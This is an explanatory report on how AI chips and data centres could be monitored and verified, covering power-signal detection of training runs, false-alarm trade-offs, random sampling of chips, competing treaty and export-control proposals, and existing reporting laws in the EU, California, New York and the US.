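# Monitoring AI Compute and Data Centres: Sensors, Alert Review and False Alarms

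## What is monitored, and how a signal becomes an alert

AI compute is the specialised chips that companies and states use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. Monitoring it means collecting information about the chips, the buildings that hold them and the work they do, so that an outside party can check whether the chips' owner follows a rule. The rule may be a national law, a condition on an export licence or, some day, a treaty. The owner is the *operator*, and the company, agency or state that checks its claims is the *verifier*.

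The two kinds of work that matter here are *training*, which makes or changes a model, and *inference*, which runs a finished one, for example to answer a user's question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The largest runs of 2024 took very roughly 10^25 FLOP.

### Why rules attach to compute

Making an advanced model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A dataset or program can be carried across a border on a small disk. Compute is harder to hide, because ten thousand chips need lorries to move them and a building with its own substation to run them.

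*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the usual argument for governing AI through compute, which rests on four properties. Compute is detectable because large-scale training occupies thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data centre. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and knows how many operations each can do per second. Finally, very few firms make the chips. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, so a regulator could start there when compiling a list of chips.

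*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the things that rules could attach to. Electricity leaves a large physical trace but has many other uses. Algorithms for large models are fairly specialised but take up almost no space. Chips are both specialised and bulky, so a verifier can account for them without inspecting much else.

Compute is still a proxy for what regulators worry about. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models could be dangerous even if they use little compute, and that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of a given capability. Shavit (2023) adds in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that once a model exists, people can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without leaving a trace and run them on consumer hardware. Monitoring compute therefore helps regulators track the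 training and large-scale use of large models, but does little about small or stolen ones.

### The facility, the chips, the job and the customer

An AI data centre draws power, gives off heat and is visible in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that many papers use as a unit). A utility would notice such a load but would not know what it was for, because several hundred ordinary data centres worldwide and some cryptocurrency mines draw as much.

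Chips have serial numbers and can be counted, so monitoring them means establishing how many there are, who owns them and where they are. In Shavit's design, an inspector checks that a chip's serial number matches the one on the list, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, and then looks for signs of tampering. A complete count of chips would let a verifier work out the most that an operator could do with them, but not what the operator actually does.

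The same chips can train a language model, serve one to millions of users or simulate the climate, and these jobs look much alike from outside the building. Evidence of which job is running has to come from closer to the chips: records stored on them, the traffic between them, or the detailed pattern of the power they draw.

The customer comes in because many operators rent their chips out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider could turn its allocation logs and billing records into a FLOP total for each customer:

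*FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips*

If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that peak, the total is about 10^25 FLOP. A limit on training runs should use this total because it measures work done over a period. A cap on how much capacity a customer may hold at any moment should use the combined peak rate of all the rented chips. Either count fails if the customer spreads the work over several providers that do not share information.

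US export controls already depend partly on who a data centre's customers are. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries.

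The chip, the building, the job and the customer are worth treating separately, because one can comply with the rules while another violates them. A smuggled chip can sit in an operator's declared building. A registered chip in the right building can run a forbidden job, and a permitted job can belong to a customer who was never allowed to rent the chip.

### What monitoring has to establish

Baker and colleagues give the verifier two goals: to confirm that declared compute is being used as the operator claims and within the rules, and to confirm that no large undeclared compute exists. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

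Either goal can fail in two ways. An operator can lie about a job, or describe it truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks a rule. Undeclared work can run in the spare hours of a known data centre or in a data centre that nobody has reported. A cheating operator will pick whichever option is least likely to be discovered, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues also note that an operator might split a violation between a known site and a hidden one, so they suggest stricter limits on each part.

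Most methods do only part of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a hash (a short fingerprint) of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. The method applies to known sites, and hidden sites are outside the paper's scope. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten sources of evidence, from satellite images and customs data to whistleblowers and automatic reports from chips. They judged none foolproof and recommended using several together.

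### One alert, from the meter to the decision

In this hypothetical case, an agreement requires operators to give notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP. One operator has declared a site with 10,000 chips and a 10-megawatt supply, and says the site is used only for inference.

The verifier has a power meter on the incoming cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* why a meter might be enough to detect training. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. Power use rises and falls with the cycle. Inference for many users has no shared cycle. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, could detect the training cycle.

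**The automatic rule.** Software scores each five-minute stretch of readings for how steady a beat it contains. The verifier sets a threshold that 1% of stretches from honest operation would exceed. A day has 288 stretches, so alerting on every one above the threshold would produce about three false alarms a day. The verifier therefore requires high scores to persist before an alert is raised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a rule of this sort on readings from a current probe clamped to a single chip's supply. An alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

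At 3:10 one morning, the alert condition is met and the software opens a case. It has detected a regular beat in the power supply, but people have to determine whether the beat comes from training.

In the first review, an analyst looks for ordinary explanations, such as a faulty meter or scheduled maintenance. Kimpson and colleagues list several other causes of a training-like beat, including the chips' own power controllers and bulk inference run in synchronised batches. The analyst finds nothing in the records that explains this beat, which lasted nine hours.

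**The request for explanation.** The operator replies that a customer was testing a finished model on a very large set of questions, and sends the allocation logs and the bill. Nine hours on all 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula above, just over 1% of the notification threshold. Even if the job was training, one night would not have reached the threshold, but it would have made the operator's declaration false, and about eleven weeks of such nights would add up to a notifiable run.

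The reviewer must decide whether the alert was an error, remains unexplained or shows a breach. It was an error if the logs match the signal's regular pattern to the minute and a rerun of part of the job gives the same output. It remains unexplained if the operator has lost the logs, and it shows a breach if the logs record weeks of training.

If an alert turns out to be a false alarm, the verifier closes the case and may add that type of job to a list of known causes. It does so with some care, because a cheating operator may try to make its own work resemble a job on the list. For unexplained alerts, Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive access than the rules normally allow, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and a partial penalty. If a breach is proven, the case goes to whoever has the power to punish it.

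Most of this chain exists only in proposals. The commercial records already exist because cloud providers need them to send invoices, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the data providers already hold cover the core indicators a regulator would want. The power meter is a research idea, with evidence from simulated data centres and measurements of one chip. Baker and colleagues say an adversary could probably get around their own on-chip and external devices until much more research is done. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that US congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

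### False alarms and missed violations

The rule at the invented site can result in a *false alarm*, which is an alert when the operator has committed no breach, or a *missed violation*, which is a breach that raises no alert.

For a given sensor and scoring method, reducing false alarms increases missed detections, and vice versa. Scores vary from hour to hour for both honest work and hidden training, and the two ranges usually overlap. If the verifier raises the alert threshold, fewer hours of either kind will trigger an alert.

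In one version of Kimpson's single-chip experiment, the detector learned what "normal" looks like only from recordings of a chip generating text. When Kimpson also set the threshold from text generation alone, the detector flagged every window in which training ran alongside the declared work, but it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Kimpson then added idle recordings to the data used to set the threshold and changed nothing else. The threshold rose and the false alarms stopped, but the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test.

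Better information improves detection. When the detector had learned from all the declared kinds of work, including idling, it caught all 188 episodes and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A second sensor or a longer observation period can also help by providing more information.

A detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues report detecting at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, for a simulated operator who does not try to hide. Reporting both rates is new. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. How many false alarms a 1% rate means in practice also depends on how rare real violations are, so it has to be calculated separately.

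### Checking a random sample

A verifier who cannot watch everything can check a random sample of chips, jobs or days. Suppose that a share *p* of the items is bad. One random check misses the bad ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not depend on the total number of items, so if 1% of chips are bad, 300 checks work as well on a million chips as on ten thousand, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. At *p* = 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks.

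The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad item they check. If they recognise only half of the bad chips they examine, *p* is effectively halved, and 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding at least one.

Shavit applied this reasoning to chips that would store occasional snapshots of the model they were training. A training run of a given size needs a minimum number of chips, and those chips are a smaller share of the total when the owner has more of them. Based on Shavit's 2023 figures, a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would require about 770 inspections a year at an owner with 100,000 H100s. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about thirty times smaller, the number rises to over 24,000.

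Inspectors choose their sample from a list of chips, so they will never check an unlisted chip, however large the sample. Shavit's scheme therefore includes tracking chips from the factory onwards. That comes too late for the hundreds of thousands of chips that makers had already sold by 2023. Many of those chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may never locate some of them.

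## Five views of how AI compute should be monitored

People disagree about how to monitor AI compute mostly because they fear different violations. An incomplete list of chips can be useful to an export-control official worried about one suspicious shipment, but not to a negotiator who has to assure a legislature that a rival state has no secret training programme. These disagreements have produced five broad views, which overlap, and some organisations hold two or three of them at once.

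### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research behind the next AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of that work.

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found the letter's request general enough to fit many different policies. IFP proposed a narrower version in which governments would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making the research safer.

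A rule like that is hard to monitor because the restricted work and the encouraged work would run on the same chips in the same building. IFP thinks a government could enforce it at home today by threatening legal action, but that doing so might put US companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. An international version would need a way to check that the other side is complying, and IFP admits that no technology for this is mature. Barely 50 people in the world work on the technical problem, by a count IFP calls optimistic.

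Much of what IFP wants governments to build is therefore test equipment. A single current AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions, so IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry that would give researchers shared hardware. The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and makes mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The next step would be a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. IFP also recommends tighter chip export controls and more intelligence collection, so its programme draws on several of the views below.

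### Track the chips and their buyers

The Chip Security Act would make US chip sellers check where exported chips are. Its sponsors want to keep those chips from buyers whom export rules exclude, especially in China. In their view, the violation is a sale, resale or rental to such a buyer, so the useful evidence is who bought the chip, who uses it and where it is now. The seller's compliance staff would review a discrepancy first, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would decide what to do about it.

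The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require persuading China, because a seller can refuse an order and a government can punish sellers within its jurisdiction.

Some of the paperwork already exists. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling some chips, but not others, to China. By his account, chip makers must identify their customers as a bank would, prove that those customers identify their own customers, and certify how well the customers' customers protect the chips from theft. They must also certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model they train on the chips without informing the US government. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than reported.

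Supporters of this approach concede that it misses some chips. Two of IFP's 23 recommendations are to close gaps in the chip controls and to make sure that BIS can still see where US chips are sold. A deeper weakness is that a chip with the right owner and address can still be used for the work the exporting country feared. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considered agreements in which one state passes AI chips to another. They expect later misuse to remain the main obstacle to such deals, since the recipient cannot convincingly show that it will not use the chips against the sender's interests. US export rules also do not cover chips that China makes for itself.

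### Watch from outside, and inspect when something looks wrong

People who hold the second view worry most about a large undeclared programme. They would rely on crude signals that are available now, such as satellite images, infrared readings, power use, shipping records and informants. Wasil and colleagues took a similar view in 2024, recommending a combination of several sources of evidence, although none was foolproof.

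IFP argues for acting quickly because rapid progress in AI may push companies or governments into a deal before more precise monitoring instruments are ready. Intelligence agencies would then probably have to do much of the work of certifying that the other side was complying. IFP wants US agencies to start finding out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. The agencies would draw on intercepted communications, human informants, satellite and infrared images, and ongoing tracking of the chip supply chain. The proposal is modelled on how US intelligence tracks fissile material to help the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors then investigate.

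The agency's analysts would review the first signal, but it would justify only a question or a visit. Treating it as proof would risk repeating the mistake intelligence services made over Iraq, when they relied on ambiguous indicators and were overconfident about weapons of mass destruction.

Outside signals reveal little about what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a rival's investment in compute and power, and make it harder to hide whole sites. They do not think cyberattacks and spying can give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A treaty that depended on outside signals would therefore have to set blunt limits. IFP accepts this, and says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres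 down. Without better technology, it says, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

### Capture evidence inside, and check samples of it

In the third view, two states each assume that the other will cheat and will also use the inspection to steal secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes the worst case for both sides, in which the operator and the verifier are each a government acting together with all its companies.

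He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. He argues that a system that could catch this could also catch the use of an unapproved model or a hidden training run. A FLOP total would not reveal the influence campaign, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

His design separates recording evidence from evaluating it. Network taps record the data passing in and out of the servers. The operator keeps the readable data, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. Later the verifier picks a random sample of the hashes and demands the data behind them, which the operator must feed into a sealed set of computers on its own site. The set would have at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each does the same check, and nothing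 leaves the sealed set unless their answers match. The operator cannot substitute different data at this stage because it would not match the hashes.

The reason for checking only samples comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied adversaries that will cheat only if they can stay hidden. Such an adversary has no reason to cheat when

*probability of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating*

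If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it stood to gain from cheating, a detection probability slightly above 10% would be enough to deter it. The verifier also needs to catch a cheater only once, which is much easier than stopping every possible breach. Cankaya hopes to do this for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.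 Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

Harack and colleagues differ from Cankaya over where the checking should take place. They would send the sensitive data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya would rather not let it leave the operator's building even in encrypted form, though he concedes that a sealed room in every facility means more places where secrets could leak. One of the two systems Harack and colleagues describe also relies on security features already in some leading AI chips, whereas Cankaya trusts only processors that the relying party has had made in its own country.

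Cankaya acknowledges that he has not solved the problem of interpreting a failed hash match, which could result from an evasion attempt, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The threat of detection no longer deters an operator who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that always end in a verdict of error or malice. This is a demanding requirement because it doesn't allow them to conclude that an alert remains unexplained.

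Some readers who commented on the draft thought this problem could make the whole design unworkable. Judging what a model was used for requires software that can interpret the samples, and Cankaya suggests AI inspectors. One commenter expected such inspectors to flag so many innocent cases that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to ignore their alerts, and contrasted them with a hard FLOP limit or a list of permitted models. Another pointed out that a cheater could succeed without avoiding the samples, by keeping its violations about as suspicious as ordinary errors and waiting until repeated false alarms led the verifier to dismiss them.

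These commenters have a good point about deterrence, because in the inequality above a detection counts only if the verifier acts on it. But a fixed FLOP limit avoids the problem by leaving out rules about how compute is used, so the choice between the two approaches depends on whether governments need such rules.

The design does not cover undeclared data centres. When a commenter objected that a government could build some without telling anyone, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and said solving it was more a matter of politics than technology.

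### Gather the chips under inspectors

If hidden chips are the weak point, one answer is to ban keeping a significant number of chips outside declared sites. Two detailed proposals would do this, for rather different purposes.

The AI Futures Project, a group known for the forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

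In the system Alexander summarises, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips register with the government and accept inspections. Owners need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and somebody must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, the chips carry cryptographic software that lets either the US or the Chinese government stop them at any time. This technology may not be ready in time, in which case cruder kill switches would have to be used instead.

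Plan A is meant to stop one side from secretly racing ahead, and to keep whichever company or government wins the race from gaining far too much power. It calls for AI capabilities to rise slowly under a shared ceiling, with the research in public view. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants to stop its development. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared sites. They would then update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken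 chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit well below the largest runs of 2024. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance notice and can go ahead only if the treaty's agency does not object. Inspectors could check compliance using cameras, power readings, reports from the chips and reruns of declared work. They could also make up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in any one country, with access due within 24 hours.

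MIRI would require owners to switch off their chips whenever inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. This removes the need to wait five years for better instruments, but it could leave a great deal of expensive hardware idle.

Even a threshold of 16 chips would miss some smaller training jobs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small cluster poses little threat to the main ban. But it could reach the limit for further training in about six months, and the level that requires advance notice in 18 days. For these smaller jobs, the treaty would have to rely on sales records, informants and honesty. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need further study, and says its staff are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

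### The case that monitoring will not work

Some critics doubt that anyone can do what the third and fourth views require. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, says he played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls. He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving the privacy and freedom of nearly all other users. He concluded that probably no such method existed, and he believes the history of computing offers no meaningful precedent for it. He does not reject all controls on chips.

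Cankaya and the Oxford group have since described such methods, but their designs are not working systems. The designs also check afterwards whether a rule was broken, which is easier than preventing the breach, so nobody has yet shown that thedavidsj is wrong.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a rerun job gives exactly the same result only if every part of the software behaves the same way each time, and any update can change that behaviour. If monitored data centres have to freeze their software, the commenter argued, both honest and dishonest operators will move serious work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal for inference, and that his own tests had found true randomness only where there were race conditions between parallel operations. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous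 ones. Cankaya calls inference and training very different problems and suggests starting with inference.

### The case that monitoring is surveillance

*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 opinion article, warns of function creep, the tendency for a tool to be used beyond its original purpose. Its example is facial recognition, which police may first adopt to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. Controls in chips could likewise make it easy for a government to watch or shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it disfavoured.

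Almost as soon as Plan A came out, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the plan gives governments physical access, through optical taps, to readable copies of whatever passes through AI models. In the plan's scenario, most of the economy runs on those models. The plan promises that some consumer services will keep no record of what users type. But according to the critique, the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. If both caps were full, about one chip in a million would carry the guarantee. Plan A also has no arrangements to make a state keep its promise to users, although it has elaborate ones to keep either state from leaving the deal.

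Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax have to register, accept inspections and keep records, and this has not led to a police state. He guesses that regulation would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of annoyance among US industries to the 95th. It might also add a few percent to chip prices, while the price of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. He adds that much of what people fear has already happened. Banks report suspicious payments, the January 2026 rules made chip makers investigate their customers, and OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

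Most of this answers a different complaint. The critique of Plan A is about the government seeing the equivalent of what every patient says to a doctor, which registering a Xanax factory does not reveal. Alexander points out that the plan calls for consumer AI to keep no data, but the caps make that a weak defence. A Plan A author gave a better one in the comments on the critique, writing that the plan would still work fairly well if a much larger share of services kept no records. He conceded that the United States and China might adopt the plan and then drop its protections, but argued that the same was true of every available alternative.

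The sealed rooms of the third view protect one state's secrets from another, which helps only in part. Cankaya's system would release only information the two governments had agreed on beforehand, and he assumes that each government works closely with its own companies. If both governments wanted to know which of their citizens used AI to organise protests, the hardware would not stop them.

### The case that the danger lies in small or scattered computing

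Some object that monitoring large data centres is pointless if people can do the dangerous work elsewhere, for example on phones and home computers. Alexander replies that slow connections and limited memory make many small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests. By mid-2026, the largest successful training run spread over many places had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to gather in secret. It acknowledges that growth in consumer hardware could change this. If production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, the plan calls for capping it, redesigning consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

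These figures address the phones better than they address small data centres full of dedicated AI chips. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution rather than a prediction, that large-scale training across such sites will become practical. If it does, a verifier will have to find and check many small buildings as well as a few big ones.

Better algorithms are a harder problem for compute monitoring. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected that researchers, if they stayed free to publish, would probably find a method efficient enough to give superhuman ability on modest hardware. A register of data centres would then matter little. Another reader thought this unlikely, saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no source for the figure. Others noted that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress.

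The first commenter wanted to restrict what AI researchers may publish. A Plan A author was open to the idea but worried that it would leave the public less able to judge the risks. MIRI's draft treaty goes further by restricting research into more efficient training, including methods for training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware. To enforce this, the treaty's agency could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and live, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures answer the small-compute objection about as well as anything could, but they make the surveillance objection much stronger.

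### The questions that divide the views

The third view depends most on whether anyone can find hidden sites, since its own instruments work only at declared ones. IFP and Harack and colleagues both look to national intelligence agencies to find them. If those agencies can reliably find a site with thousands of chips but not one with a few hundred, then whether that is enough depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs.

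Locating individual chips matters more to the export-control camp, whose rules still apply when a chip changes owners. It would also help inspectors at declared sites, because a missing chip might be the first sign of an undeclared site.

People who believe it is possible to check what chips are doing can imagine an agreement that permits most AI work and forbids a little of it. Those who doubt it, such as thedavidsj, have to choose between leaving chips largely alone and restricting them wholesale. MIRI's rule that unverifiable chips must stay off is based on the assumption that wholesale restriction is worth its drawbacks.

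The views also differ in how many false alarms would be acceptable. A coarse system can tolerate a fair number if each one leads only to a telephone call. The fourth view limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so few can be used on innocent sites. A high rate of false alarms might make Cankaya's system ineffective, because deterrence fails once the verifier stops believing its own alerts.

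**Who judges, and who acts?** The candidates for these roles include a chip maker's compliance department, an intelligence agency, a sealed room of computers, an international body and two governments that can each switch off the other's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns against the last of these, because Plan A gives both states this power without a procedure for settling disputes before one of them uses it. In the scenario, the two countries' presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. A Plan A author replied that even this would be better than no agreement, and invited better ideas. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. With AI, the critic said, the signal that a rival's system had become dangerous would instead come from a panel of experts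 who often disagree.

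## What companies must report, and how reports are checked against chip records

Most plans for monitoring AI compute start from a declaration, in which the operator tells the verifier what it owns and how it uses it. A declaration proves little by itself, but it commits the operator to figures that someone can check against other records, such as the chip maker's invoices, the utility's connection agreement or the operator's own previous report. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require only parts of such a declaration, mostly the parts that describe models.

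### What a useful declaration contains

For each site, a useful declaration gives the address, the owner and its ultimate parent company, the number of AI chips of each type, and the building's power capacity. It also lists the large customers, the large training runs, and the chips that have arrived, left, failed or changed owner since the last report.

Each reported figure limits what the others can plausibly be. If 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, then a company that declares 10,000 of them at a site with a 30-megawatt supply has enough power there for another 20,000. This may be innocent, since companies can secure power long before they fill a building. The verifier can ask what the spare power is for, and if it is for future chips, later reports should list them.

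The number of chips also limits how much training a company can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. They provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the site's records account for 6.5 million of them. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 700,000 chip-hours could do about 10^24 FLOP. That is too little to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, but ten such months would be enough, so the verifier has to carry unexplained hours forward from report to report.

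The minimum size at which a site must report is harder to set. If a cheater can split a large run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, as Scher and Thiergart expect, the verifier has to collect declarations from fairly small sites, so many more owners who aren't cheating will also have to report.

### Reports on an event and reports on a date

An operator must file an event-triggered report when a specified event occurs, such as a training run passing a threshold or a new customer taking a large share of a site. The verifier learns of these events early, and operators with nothing to report have no paperwork. But if an operator files nothing, the verifier cannot tell whether no event occurred or the operator failed to report one. The operator has also made no statement that an inspector could later disprove.

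A periodic report is due on a fixed date even if nothing has happened, so the operator has to sign a statement of "no change" that an inspector can test. But periodic reports can arrive too late. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP, so a run of that size could start the day after one quarterly report and finish two months before the next. Periodic reports work better when combined with reports triggered by specific events. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would require a register every 90 days and 14 days' notice of any move.

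An operator may also refuse to report at all. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or making the refusal itself an offence. Otherwise an operator with something to hide would do better to refuse than to file a false report.

### What a FLOP threshold catches and misses

Most laws that require developers to report use a training run's total FLOP as the trigger. This is convenient because a developer can work out the total before the run, since it has to reserve the chips, and an auditor can work it out afterwards from the bills.

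A compute threshold is the same whether the model forecasts the weather or writes malicious software. It also gets cheaper to reach. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million if an H100 rented for $2 an hour, and many companies can afford that. If regulators keep the threshold unchanged while prices fall, they will receive more and more notices about models well behind the frontier.

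Besides the narrow models that Sastry and colleagues worried about, the threshold misses small general models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. It also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. A training total also leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, although using more can improve the answers.

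Scher and Thiergart used training size as their example partly because it breaks down into things a verifier can check. They warn that agreements may later have to cover inference or the further training of existing models. Baker and colleagues argue that even if a verifier could prove that every run stayed below some number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the number is related to the danger.

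Legislators have tried to fix the threshold by adding other tests, such as a developer's revenue, the type of training data or a regulator's judgement.

### Laws that make developers report models

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The duty can therefore begin before training ends. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

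These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them a year later. Developers must also keep technical documents stating the training compute, training time and energy used, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They don't have to list their chips or say where the chips are. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or reports nothing because it claims to be below the threshold, the AI Office has no register of chips to check the claim against.

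California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model it covers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

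New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with much the same thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge. Neither state requires developers to report how many chips they have.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposals

The United States briefly required reports on compute itself. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very large models and from anyone who owned a very large cluster of chips. For models, the interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, it was a peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections, equal to roughly 100,000 H100s. Owners had to report each cluster's location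 and computing power.

In September 2024, BIS proposed making this reporting regular. Every quarter, companies would have reported what they had done and what they planned to do in the next six months, then answered follow-up questions. The plans would have covered training runs that start and finish between two reports.

A separate Commerce proposal of January 2024 would have required US companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could lead to the training of a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised either proposal.

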